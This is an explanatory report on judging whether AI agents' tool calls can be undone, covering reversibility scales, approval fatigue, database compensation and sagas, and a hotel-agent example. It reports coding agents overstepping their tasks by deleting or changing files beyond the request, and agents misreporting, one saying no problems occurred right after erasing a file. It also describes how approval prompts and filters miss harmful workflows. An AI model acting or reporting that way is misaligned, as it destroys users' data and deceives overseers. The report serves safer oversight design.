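# Judging which actions by AI agents can be undone, and by whom

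## What it means to undo an agent's action

In the oversight of AI agents, reversibility is the extent to which someone can undo what an agent has done. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code, calling other software or sending messages. The field has no agreed definition of an agent, and this one follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the AI company's models. Tools let a language model do more than produce text. It can edit files, move money, write to customers and delete data, so the people responsible for it must decide which actions it may take freely and which need a check first.

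The model only writes requests. Each request, known as a tool call, names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the file to delete or the address and text of a message. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then makes its next request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with hundreds of these rounds.

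The message a tool returns to an agent can differ from what the tool did. For example, a customer's payment may go through just before the connection drops, so the agent receives an error. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well agents recover from failures, therefore separates the returned message from the change the tool makes elsewhere. An effect is any change that a tool call makes outside the agent, including what other people learn from it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which sorts tool calls into five classes from no effect to irreversible, emphasizes that what people learn is part of the effect, because people who have read a public post still know what it said after someone deletes it.

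### Why overseers sort actions

Asking a person to approve every tool call as a safeguard is slow and wears people out. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. A third of the respondents who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful about them over time. The true share is probably higher, since people rarely overstate their carelessness. This is usually called approval fatigue, in which, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts it, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

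Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests how poorly people can screen an agent's actions. The company hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and partway through each session it swapped one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated reviewer that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so the 13.6 percent may well understate how carefully people guard their own data. The decline over a session is harder to explain this way, because the testers had equally little at stake at the start.

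Fatigue only partly explains why people approve actions they should reject. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 40 percent of this overreach, and 12 of them allowed the agent to delete an old timesheet permanently, though the task did not call for it. Eighteen prompts are hardly exhausting, so a plausible-looking request was enough to get these approvals.

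Letting agents act without any checks can also cause harm. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Among cases where the reports showed whether the victims could recover, 40 percent involved permanent loss, either of everything affected (23 percent) or of part of it (17 percent). Another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 percent were easy to repair. People report disasters more readily than near misses, so these rates don't apply to agent work in general. Anthropic estimated a more general rate from nearly a million tool calls, of which 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An AI model classified the calls without being able to inspect the systems behind them.

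Together, the two figures support sorting actions by whether they can be undone. Actions that nobody can repair seem to be rare among tool calls but common among the accidents people complain about. At a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent that makes 300 calls would make two or three that cannot be taken back. A reviewer can give real attention to three requests, but it is hard to know which three need it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists flagging irreversible actions among the forms of oversight that go beyond a plain yes or no.

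### Resetting, restoring and compensating

"Undo" works in a word processor because everything that changed is in the program's own memory. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary software through its windows and buttons, warns that this stops working once a task spans several applications, because the changes have lasting effects outside the programs' own memory. For agents, "undo" covers three different operations.

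Undoing an agent's action can mean resetting the agent. An agent works from its context, the running text of instructions, earlier steps and tool results, and often from stored memory as well. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) treats this internal state separately from the state of the world. Because the context is data, anyone with access to it can cut it back to an earlier point, whereas the state of the world can be only partly restored.

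Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has separate menu options for undoing the conversation and undoing changes to files. According to Anthropic's documentation, "restore conversation" returns the agent to an earlier message and leaves the files as they are, while "restore code" reverts the files and keeps the conversation. "Restore code" reverts only the edits that the agent made with its file-editing tools, so a file it changed through a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, stays changed. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the saved copies also don't cover databases, deployments and other remote systems.

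Suppose an agent emails a customer the wrong price, and its operator rewinds the agent's context to the moment before the message. The customer still has the email, and the rewind may make matters worse, because the agent has no record of the email and may write again, perhaps with a different price. A careless reset destroys the link between a commitment and the internal state that authorised it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's commitments to outside parties must remain traceable to that state.

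To restore, by contrast, is to bring back exactly the state that existed before the action. Zhai and colleagues put this as algebra. An action *a* is reversible if there is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id,

which means that carrying out *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as though neither had happened. Setting a flag and unsetting it is their example. Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, has a looser test, which *POLAR* (2026) recounts: an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the initial state. Neither definition says who is able to take those further actions.

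Waghmare and Sufi are stricter, and more useful to an overseer. They set three requirements for exact restoration:

- a full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action;
- the party doing the undoing can already write that state back without another person's intervention;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The mistaken email fails the third requirement. Even if the sender could remove it from the customer's mailbox, the customer might already have read it.

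The remaining option is to compensate, which means taking a further action that leads to an acceptable state, though not the original one. The sender of a wrong price can send a correction, and a traveller can cancel a ticket and pay the fee. Zhai and colleagues consider the result acceptable if it satisfies the user's revised instructions, and Waghmare and Sufi if the party on whose authority the agent acts accepts the difference. Both definitions consider only the agent's side of the transaction, so a customer who turned down another offer because of the wrong price has no say in whether the correction is acceptable. This may be why the two papers disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent message as compensable because a correction can put the task back on course, while Waghmare and Sufi count content deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible because nobody can recall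 what it disclosed.

### Severity, permission and the chance of error

Whether an action can be undone is separate from how harmful it is, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, an agent at a clinic might switch off the online appointment page by changing one setting. A member of staff can restore the system exactly by changing the setting back, which takes seconds, but patients who could not get an appointment that morning have still been harmed. A verdict of "reversible" therefore has to say what it covers, which here is only the setting. Conversely, a routine meeting reminder can't be unsent, but almost nobody would want to unsend it. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, a group of calls that sent such reminders automatically had an average risk score of 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 10, again scored by a model.

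Some scales combine reversibility and the size of the harm in one score. Anthropic graded sessions for harm from 0, a fully reversible change confined to the local workspace, to 10, irreversible harm to a whole company. A combined score is reasonable for ranking incidents after the fact, but an overseer who sees a 7 cannot tell whether to prepare a backup or prevent the action altogether.

Whether an agent was permitted to take an action is also separate from whether the action can be undone. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues asked an agent to change a single project but gave it access to the entire workspace, and the agent changed other projects too. This broke no access rule, and the access rules didn't affect whether anyone could restore the old versions. A forbidden action, such as renaming a file in a folder the agent was told to leave alone, may take only a moment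 to reverse, while a permitted one, such as paying a supplier, may be very hard to reverse. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners consider whether they can undo an action as well as what type of action it is, and recommend that approval prompts show whether a rollback exists and how it works.

Waghmare and Sufi classify a tool call on the assumption that it succeeds as requested, so the class doesn't indicate whether the request was a good idea. A highly reliable agent rarely deletes the wrong file, but when it deletes the only copy, the loss is as complete as if a clumsy agent had done it. The agent's own account is also a poor guide to whether something went wrong. In 68 percent of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could establish how the agent reacted, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, and one agent stated that no problems had occurred right after it erased a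 file.

### Why the question needs four details

Whether an agent's action can be undone can depend on the surroundings, the date and who would undo it, as well as on the action itself. The question "Can it be undone?" doesn't specify those other conditions.

Judging whether an action can be undone requires looking at its arguments as well as the tool. A tool that harmlessly deletes a scratch file can also delete a user's home directory. This happened in one of the reports Zhong and colleagues gathered, when an agent tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde. The command line interprets a tilde that isn't quoted or escaped as the home directory, so the agent deleted that instead.

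Whether an action can be undone may depend on its surroundings, even when its arguments are identical. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text, then reopened them to see whether the text came back. A plain text box came back intact in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, and empty in Safari. The researchers operated Safari differently, so the browser itself may not explain the difference. In all three browsers, the text survived if the page saved every keystroke locally and was lost if the page used a rich-text editor without saving. An overseer who saw only the label "close tab" could not have told these cases apart. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a command that builds a program. The command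 looks harmless in an approval prompt, but if one of the program's borrowed components is malicious, it also reads the user's secret keys.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on how much time has passed. By default, Claude Code deletes its saved copies of files about 30 days after a session last stored one, so a user who can rewind an edit this week may not be able to next month. The longer a change stands, the more other people build on it, and rolling it back can then erase their work.

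Finally, whether an action can be undone depends on who is trying to undo it. If only a cloud storage company's engineers can retrieve a deleted disk, they can undo the deletion, but the agent and the customer depend on the engineers' willingness to help. The full question is therefore whether a given person can undo a given tool call in a given environment by a given date.

### A hotel company's agent

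An invented example will carry these distinctions into the practical steps. A hotel company gives an agent access to its booking system, its payment provider, its email account and its cloud storage. In one afternoon the agent makes four tool calls:

1. It changes a guest's booking.
2. It charges the guest's card 400 dollars.
3. It emails the guest about the change.
4. It deletes an old storage volume, a virtual disk that the company rents from a cloud provider.

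The next morning a manager finds something wrong with each of these actions. Resetting the agent would not reverse the booking change, the charge or the email, or restore the deleted volume. The manager does not yet know what can be undone. For example, whether anyone can restore the volume depends on what copies exist, who holds them and how long the provider keeps deleted disks, and the manager cannot learn any of this from the words "delete volume".

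For each of the four actions, the manager needs answers to these questions:

- How reversible is it, on a scale that two people would apply in the same way?
- What operation would reverse it, and what must the company save beforehand for that operation to work?
- What harm would remain afterwards, and could money make it good?
- Who can carry out the reversal, until when, and whose consent do they need?
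- What label should the tool call have carried before the agent made it, and on what evidence?
- What would the reversal cost, and whose later work might it destroy?
- Should the agent have been free to act, or should it have had to wait for a person?
- Has anyone tried the reversal and checked that it works?

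## Choosing a scale of reversibility

A shared scale lets the person who sets an agent's permissions and the person who later repairs its mistakes mean the same thing by "reversible". Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes and suggest how much autonomy an agent should have in each. The examples below are tools from their experiments. Three belong to Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files.

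| Class | Criterion | Suggested autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes, among the effects that the label covers | Act freely | Listing the changes selected for the next version in Git |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the acting party can write it back, and nobody outside its control has seen the change | Act, then notify | Saving a new version in Git |
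| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an accepted equivalent state, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask first, or stay within a pre-approved budget | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; changes to access, credentials, availability or physical things also belong here | Ask every time | Clearing the selection of changes for the next version in Git |
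| R4, irreversible | The action discloses something, destroys something for good, or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone, though a person may authorise the action | Running a write command on a database |

R1 is a narrow class because an action must meet all three conditions for exact restoration. An audit log that lists every old price in a web shop meets only the first. Someone else must change the prices back if the agent lacks permission, and restoring the old price doesn't undo a sale already made at the wrong one.

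The difference between R1 and R2 can be very small. Waghmare and Sufi created a database table that numbered its own rows, then deleted it, and found that the database had kept an empty internal table for the numbering. They class creating a table as compensable because deleting it did not restore the earlier state exactly, though hardly anyone would mind what was left behind.

The write command shows how much an action's class depends on preparation. The tool made its changes permanent immediately, so the database's rollback command could not undo them. But the researchers could restore the old values when they had saved them beforehand. Under the scale, an operator may lower an action's class because of such preparation if they document the reason, but may never do so for a disclosure.

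### Rival scales

Zhai and colleagues designed their scale for a different situation, in which a user changes the instructions while the agent is still working. They sort actions into four classes by what each does to the state of the world:

- An action *a* is idempotent if it doesn't modify the world, which they write as exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*). Reading a file is an example.
- It is reversible if it has an exact inverse.
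- It is compensable if it has no exact inverse, but some action comp(*a*) can follow it and leave the world in a state that is acceptable under the new instructions.
- It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. Their examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

The formula for "idempotent" doesn't match the description, which is of an action that changes nothing. The formula requires only that doing something twice has the same result as doing it once, and deleting a file meets that condition. An overseer who relied on the formula would let the agent delete files freely. The condition for an action that changes nothing is exec(*a*) ≡ id. Programmers care about idempotence in the formula's sense because it makes a request safe to repeat.

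The four classes differ in how hard it is to adapt when the user's new instructions conflict with something the agent has already done. An idempotent action takes no effort to undo, a reversible one takes whatever effort its inverse requires, and a compensable one leaves an unavoidable loss. After a conflicting irreversible action, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions. Zhai and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks, varying the share of tools that were idempotent or reversible. With their rollback method, the average quality of the finished work, scored from 1 to 5 by a language model, fell from 3.70 when all the tools were idempotent or reversible to 2.92 when a quarter were. But the score also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, for an agent that knew the new instructions from the start, so much of the decline probably has little to do with undoing actions.

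*Task-State Governance* sorts actions into three classes. The user can completely undo a reversible action, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form, with ordinary clicks and keystrokes. A compensatable action has lasting outside effects that a second action can counterbalance, as when a cancellation message follows a mistaken notification. An irreversible action permanently changes an outside system or has physical effects that nobody can reverse. The scale has no class for actions without effects, perhaps because the paper's prototype, TaskVM, uses the labels in a rollback menu and such actions leave nothing to roll back.

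The simplest scale labels each action reversible or irreversible, as the definition from classical planning effectively does. At the other extreme, *POLAR* replaces classes with a score from 0 to 1.

### How many classes to have

A flag that marks actions only as reversible or irreversible doesn't suit a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee. It has to group the ticket with either a file that has a saved copy or a shredded archive. Still, an extra class is only worth having if overseers treat it differently. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a separate policy for each of their five classes, but their software's default settings are close to a flag. The software refers actions in R2, R3 and R4 to a person and leaves the existing permission rules in force for R0 and R1.

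With more classes, people also have more to disagree about. Sufi reviewed a sample of tools from the pair's registry, which already had draft labels, and rated 148 of them. The ratings matched the draft for 58 of the 68 tools labeled at either end of the scale, but for only 17 of the 80 in the three middle classes. Of the 31 tools labeled "restorable", Sufi kept that label for one. Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI model had proposed them, so these figures don't measure how often independent reviewers would agree, but they do suggest that the definitions of the middle classes are loose.

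Merging classes resolves only some of the disagreement, because part of it is about what "irreversible" means. If R4 counts as irreversible and every other class as reversible, Sufi's labels match the draft labels in 109 of 148 cases, up from 75. In 35 of the 39 remaining mismatches, Sufi chose "irreversible" and the draft label was reversible.

On balance, the finer scale seems better to record. An overseer can merge R2, R3 and R4 in an approval rule when convenient, but one who has stored only a flag must re-examine every tool to recover the distinctions.

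### Whether cost should count

Zhai and colleagues treat an action as irreversible if the cost of compensating for it would be prohibitive. This is realistic, because a company that could rebuild a lost ledger only by writing to ten thousand customers will probably do without it. But whether a cost is prohibitive depends on who is paying. A 2,000-dollar fee for cancelling a ticket might be too much for a student and trivial for a bank, so two overseers could agree on every fact about the ticket and still class its purchase differently.

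Waghmare and Sufi ask whether the cost of undoing an action is bounded and knowable. A cancellation fee stated in the fare conditions meets that test, however high, and an overseer can compare it with a budget before the agent books. They also warn that a refund or delete button doesn't show that all the consequences are bounded. *Task-State Governance* leaves cost out of its definitions, so a free cancellation and a ruinously expensive one both count as compensatable.

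For decisions made in advance, a known limit is the more useful test because an overseer can check it. The class alone doesn't give enough information, though. Waghmare and Sufi would let an agent take compensable actions within a pre-approved budget, so someone has to write down the amount next to the class.

### Whether needing someone's help should count

The definitions in Zhai and colleagues require only that an inverse or a compensation exists. For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi also require that the acting party can carry it out alone. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), which describes software its authors developed at Amazon for running agents, similarly treats an effect as reversible if the harness can restore what was there.

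It makes sense to count the need for outside help when an agent works through the night. If the agent deletes a folder that only an administrator can bring back, the folder stays gone until the administrator wakes up, and possibly longer if they have other priorities. The drawback is that the same action can then fall into different classes for different agents. Deleting a folder is restorable for an agent with access to the backups and hard to recover for one without it. This is accurate, but inconvenient for anyone compiling a list of tools.

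The class "hard to recover" (R3) conflates how hard recovery is with who must do it. Losing a mailbox that a support engineer can restore in one minute is R3, and so is losing records in a fire that a historian would need a year to reconstruct. By policy, the class also includes changes to access and availability. If an agent removes a colleague's access to a folder, the action is R3 even if the agent could restore access with a single call. The colleague can't work in the meantime, which is a reason for caution, but that reason concerns harm rather than the difficulty of reversal.

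Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 combines these things. An overseer can keep the class and also record how much effort recovery takes and which person or organisation has to carry it out. "R3" alone is enough to trigger an approval request, but nobody can tell from it whom to call when something goes wrong.

### Whether disclosure is always irreversible

The scales contradict one another on the mistaken email discussed above. Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4 even if the sender can delete the stored message, while *Task-State Governance*, like Zhai and colleagues, counts a mistaken notification as compensatable.

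The argument for the strict rule is that readers keep what they have learned and copied. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which sorts effects into reversible, compensable, pausable and irreversible, recommends describing undo by its consequences because cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has already copied. Without the strict rule, an operator could also point to a backup of a customer database and call the database's publication restorable.

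The argument against the strict rule is that it puts sending a lunch reminder in the same class as leaking a medical file. Almost every action by an agent that answers customers' questions would be R4, so under the suggested policy it would need approval for every reply, which would make approval fatigue likely.

Eisenach and colleagues separate an action's label from the decision about whether to review it. Their scale runs from read-only through reversible and agent-reversible to irreversible. "Agent-reversible" means that the harness can put the agent back as it was, but outsiders may have noticed the change in the meantime. They let some irreversible actions run without review if a person has limited those actions' reach beforehand. For example, sending a version history to a shared server is irreversible because the agent can't take the files back, but the agent can do it without asking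 because its permission names the servers it may use.

The same approach would suit the customer-service agent. Its replies would keep the label "irreversible", and a person would decide in advance whom it may write to and about what. Eisenach and colleagues note that limiting the recipients is not enough, because an agent can still send something it shouldn't to an approved destination.

Even the strict rule is unsettled for the notices that many systems send automatically. Moving a meeting in a shared calendar, for instance, may email everyone invited. Waghmare and Sufi treat such notices as incidental and class the action by whether the change itself is recoverable. Moving the meeting could then be restorable, while an email from the agent with the same words would be irreversible, even though the people invited learn the same thing. This is hard to reconcile with their own condition that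 no outsider has seen the change. They concede that the boundary needs clearer guidance, and differing assumptions about outside observers were one cause of the mismatches in Sufi's review.

Counting every notice as a disclosure would push many routine edits into R4. A workable compromise is a separate class for notices that a recipient is likely to act on. Notice of a new meeting time belongs there because someone may book a train based on it, but an automatic line in an activity feed that nobody reads probably doesn't.

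### When one call has several effects

A single tool call can change a private file and post a copy of it on a public website. Waghmare and Sufi classify a call by its least reversible effect, so this one is R4. Eisenach and colleagues apply the same rule to tools, giving each tool the weakest undo guarantee among the kinds of effect it can have. Averaging would be dangerous because one permanent deletion among nine harmless edits could go unnoticed.

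Classifying a tool by the worst it can do gives many calls an overly cautious label. A tool that accepts any database command gets R4 because some commands destroy data, even if an agent only uses it to correct a phone number. Waghmare and Sufi reduce the problem with rules that check a call's arguments and assign a lower class if the call matches a narrow, recognisable form. A call that their software doesn't recognise stays at R4.

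"Worst effect" here means the effect that is hardest to undo, which may not be the most harmful. Suppose one call transfers a company's savings to the wrong supplier, who will return them for a small fee, and also sends that supplier a receipt. The receipt determines the class because it is harder to undo than the transfer. A record that keeps only "R4" omits the transfer, which somebody urgently needs to reverse. It is safer to store a class for each effect and use the highest one for approval.

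### Provisional classes for the hotel agent

The hotel manager can now assign each of the agent's four tool calls to one of the scale's five classes, but only provisionally, because the facts needed to confirm the assignments are missing.

| Tool call | Provisional class | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the booking | R2, compensable | Whether the original room is still free, whether the system kept the old entry, and whether it sent the guest a notice |
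| Charges the card 400 dollars | R2, compensable | Whether the agent can issue a refund itself, what the refund would cost, and whether the charge caused the guest other expenses |
| Emails the guest | R4, irreversible | Whether the guest has read the email or acted on it, which affects the correction but not the class |
| Deletes the storage volume | R4, irreversible, until someone finds a copy | Whether a complete copy exists, and whether the agent, the company or only the cloud provider can restore it |

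The charge would move to R3 if only a staff member could refund it. The volume has the widest range, from R1 if the agent has a full copy that it can restore itself, to R3 if recovery depends on the provider's engineers.

The choice of scale matters most for the charge and the email. Zhai and colleagues class the email as compensable and the charge as irreversible once the payment settles. A hotel company using their scale would guard its payments more closely than its messages, while one using Waghmare and Sufi's scale would guard its messages more closely.

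## Designing the reverse operation, as databases do

Classing the hotel's card charge as compensable assumes that a refund will work when someone needs it. Database engineers have spent more than forty years designing reverse operations that work in practice, and several systems for AI agents now use their methods.

### Before and after the commit

The basic unit in database engineering is the transaction, a group of changes that the database treats as one. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes three properties of a transaction. It is atomic, meaning that either all of its changes happen or none do. When a bank moves money between two accounts, the database must debit one and credit the other, or do neither. A transaction is also consistent, meaning that it changes the data correctly, and durable, meaning that its effects survive later failures.

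While a transaction runs, the database keeps the old values in a log and normally hides the new ones from other users. If something goes wrong, it can write the old values back without affecting anyone else. This works only until the commit, when the database makes the changes permanent and visible. Other people can then act on the new values, so restoring the old ones is no longer safe. Suppose a shop has 20 chairs in stock, a clerk records a delivery of 50 that never arrived, and a colleague then sells 10. The recorded stock is now 60. Writing back the old figure of 20 would erase the colleague's sale. The shop needs a new transaction that subtracts 50, which leaves the correct figure of 10.

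Some actions cannot be rolled back. *The Transaction Concept* sorts actions by how the system must handle them when a transaction fails. The system can ignore an unprotected action, such as a change to a temporary file, and must undo a protected one, such as a database update. It cannot undo a real action, such as a cash machine paying out banknotes. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, Gray cited drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile, and said that such actions can only be compensated for.

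Part of Gray's solution was to delay real actions until after the commit. The device also records that it has acted, so that it can ignore a repeated command. An agent's email is a real action, but a typical harness sends it as soon as the model generates the request, before anyone knows whether the rest of the task will succeed.

### Sagas

Committing everything at the end works badly when a task takes hours, because the long transaction ties up parts of the database and delays the shorter ones waiting behind it. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a task into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga. Each part commits on its own, and other people's transactions can run in between. If the sequence cannot finish, the database runs compensating transactions to amend the part already carried out. The drawback is that other users can see and use the results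 of an unfinished task.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the idea to agents and write it out as follows. A task consists of steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and each step *T*ᵢ has a compensation *C*ᵢ. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs *C*ⱼ₋₁, then *C*ⱼ₋₂, and so on back to *C*₁. A saga that fails at its fourth step therefore runs

*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁.

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If an agent opens an account with a supplier and then places an order through it, undoing both means canceling the order first, while the account still exists.

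The scheme has no compensation for the failed step, on the assumption that the step had no effect. An agent can't rely on that assumption, because a call that returned an error may still have taken effect. After a failed charge, the harness has to check with the payment provider whether the charge exists before it compensates for anything else.

Because other people can use the results of a half-finished saga, a compensation has to work after they have done so. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990), Korth, Levy and Silberschatz call the outcome sound if the data end up as the other people's transactions would have left them on their own. Call the original transaction *T*, the later ones *D* and the compensation *C*. If *C* exactly cancels *T* when nothing happens in between, and if *C* and *D* give the same result in either order, then

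*C* ∘ *D* ∘ *T* ≡ *D* ∘ *C* ∘ *T* ≡ *D*,

where the rightmost operation happens first. The shop's correction meets this condition, because subtracting 50 chairs and selling 10 give the same total in either order. Writing back the old stock figure does not.

The condition can fail even for simple subtraction. If the colleague had sold 30 chairs, subtracting the false delivery would leave a stock of minus 10. The order of the two operations matters in this case, because the till would have blocked the sale without the false delivery. The shop would have sold ten chairs it never had. No database entry could fix that, so someone would have to phone the customer.

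### What to prepare before a step runs

It is easiest to design a compensation before taking the step that it reverses. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) let the maker of a tool name its reverse in the tool's description. For example, the description of a tool that books flights can name the tool that cancels them. This uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents discover tools. An agent's developer can also supply the pairs. If neither does, RAC uses a language model to find a suitable tool.

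When this search finds nothing, RAC assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this assumption because raising an error instead would block many harmless operations. For example, nobody has written an "unprint" tool to reverse printing text on a screen. But tools without a known reverse also include the most dangerous ones, such as a command that wipes a disk. The opposite default is safer for an overseer. Waghmare and Sufi's scale uses it, keeping an unrecognised call in the irreversible class. A developer can then take a minute to exempt the printing tool by hand.

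A compensation also needs information, some of which exists only before the step and some only after it. The hotel must copy the old booking before the agent overwrites it, but the payment reference needed for a refund doesn't exist until the charge has gone through. Chang and Geng record confirmation numbers, prices, cancellation policies and their deadlines, and which bookings depend on which. They store these outside the language model's context because models lose track of details in long conversations.

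The system should log each step before running it. RAC marks each call as pending, runs the tool, then marks the call as completed or failed. If the machine crashes in the middle, whoever restarts it can see from the pending entry that the call may have taken effect. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) recommends the same practice, which database engineers call write-ahead logging.

Steps and compensations should also be idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect, so that the harness can safely retry them when it doesn't know whether the first attempt worked. Setting a booking's date is idempotent, but refunding $400 twice costs the hotel $800. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code that the sender attaches to a request so that software can ignore repeated commands, as Gray's device does. The receiver stores the code with its response, and if the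 code arrives again, it returns the stored response without repeating the action.

Idempotency keys work only if the receiving service supports them and the sender reuses the same key when it retries. An agent that rethinks the problem after an error may write a new request with a new key, which the service will treat as a second refund. It is therefore better for the harness to create the key and tie it to the step than to let the model choose it.

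Finally, someone has to decide what happens when a compensation fails. RAC's published procedure stops at the first failure and sends an error report to a log and to the user, but leaves all the earlier steps in place. A fuller plan would state how often to retry, which of the remaining compensations are still safe to run, and who takes over the case. Failures during recovery are common enough that *UndoBench* tests for them, and they should be tested separately.

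### Putting the point of no return late

Some tasks include a step that has no compensation. Mehrotra and colleagues worked out in 1992 how to fit such steps into a saga, and Microsoft's guidance for Azure, its cloud platform, uses nearly the same vocabulary today:

- A *compensable* step has a compensation that the system can run later.
- A *pivot* step is the point of no return. Once it succeeds, the system can only complete the task and can no longer back out.
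- A *retriable* step will eventually succeed if the system repeats it often enough.

The safe order is compensable steps first, then the pivot, then retriable steps. If a step fails before the pivot, the system can compensate for the steps already completed, and if one fails after the pivot, the system can keep retrying it. People often shorten this to "put the step that cannot be undone last", which is good advice when a task has only one such step. If it has two, the one more likely to succeed eventually should go last.

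The company cannot unsend the hotel agent's email, and it should treat the deletion of the storage volume as permanent until someone finds a copy. The agent originally emailed the guest before deleting the volume. But the cloud provider may refuse the deletion, whereas a mail server that is down for an hour will accept the same message later. If the company wants all four calls to succeed or fail together, the deletion should come before the email.

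| Order | Tool call | Kind of step | What the harness does if a later step fails | What it must save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change the booking | Compensable | Puts back the old dates and room | The old entry, before the change |
| 2 | Charge the card 400 dollars | Compensable | Refunds the charge | The payment reference, and a key for the refund |
| 3 | Delete the storage volume | Pivot | Continues to the end, since it cannot go back | The provider's confirmation |
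| 4 | Email the guest | Retriable | Not applicable, as no step follows | The final text, and a key if the mail service accepts one |

The booking comes before the charge because the company can probably reverse a booking more cheaply than a payment. The email counts as retriable only if the guest's address works, so the harness should check the address before it lets the agent delete anything.

Suppose that the agent follows this order and the cloud provider refuses the deletion, because another system is still using the volume. The failure would unfold like this:

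1. The harness asks the provider whether the volume still exists. It does, so step 3 has left nothing to reverse.
2. The harness looks up the payment reference and requests a refund of 400 dollars, with a key. The connection drops before an answer arrives.
3. The harness sends the identical request with the same key. The payment provider finds that it has already made this refund and returns the earlier result, so the guest gets 400 dollars back and not 800.
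4. The harness tries to put back the old booking. If another guest has taken the room in the meantime, this compensation fails, and the harness passes the case to the front desk along with the log.
5. The harness never sends the email, so the guest doesn't receive a confirmation of a booking that no longer exists.

The recovery works as designed, but the result is absurd because a guest has lost a valid booking change over an unrelated disk. The deletion should be a separate task, which would leave the other three calls in their original order, with the email as the pivot. Deciding which steps should be kept or undone together matters at least as much as ordering them, and it can't be done with a rule about pivots.

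A saga also reacts only to failures that a tool or a check reports. If the agent charges the wrong guest, the payment succeeds and nothing triggers a refund. When the manager discovers the mistake the next morning, the prepared compensation is still useful if the company has kept the log.

### Holding effects back until the task is complete

A designer who knows the whole task can choose the order of its steps, but an agent picks each step as it goes, so nobody can arrange them in advance. Cordon, a system by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), gets a similar result by intercepting the agent's tool calls. Changes to files go into a private copy of the workspace, where the agent can see them and continue working. Messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the whole task. If the task passes, Cordon copies the file changes into the real workspace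 and releases the contents of the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards both.

The check can catch problems that don't show up in any single call. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log and prepares a message for the engineers' chat channel. Reading logs and notifying engineers are both routine. Cordon records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one, so it can tell that the message came from a log containing a secret, even if the exact key no longer appears in the text.

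Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, such as sending out a secret or deleting files in bulk. An unprotected agent carried out the harm in all 45. Nine kinds of existing defence, including approval prompts and filters on outgoing text, stopped it in 14 cases, detected it too late in 5 and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it every time. In one case, a cleanup command stayed inside the permitted folder, so a defence based on permitted locations allowed it, but Cordon blocked it because the number of waiting deletions exceeded its limit.

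The perfect score needs some discounting because the researchers wrote the workflows around the kinds of violation that Cordon checks for. They also seem to have tested each older defence on only the five workflows in its own category, so the comparison doesn't show how well a company would do by combining several defences.

The rollback trials tested undoing more directly. The researchers scripted five sequences in which an agent damages a workspace, and ran each three times. Cordon discarded the damage in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume work in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore commands left a median of 73 differences, because they ignore files that Git isn't tracking, and the agent could not resume work in any trial. When the researchers added Git's cleanup command, the agent could resume in 12 of 15. The other three trials involved changed file permissions,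 which Git doesn't fully record.

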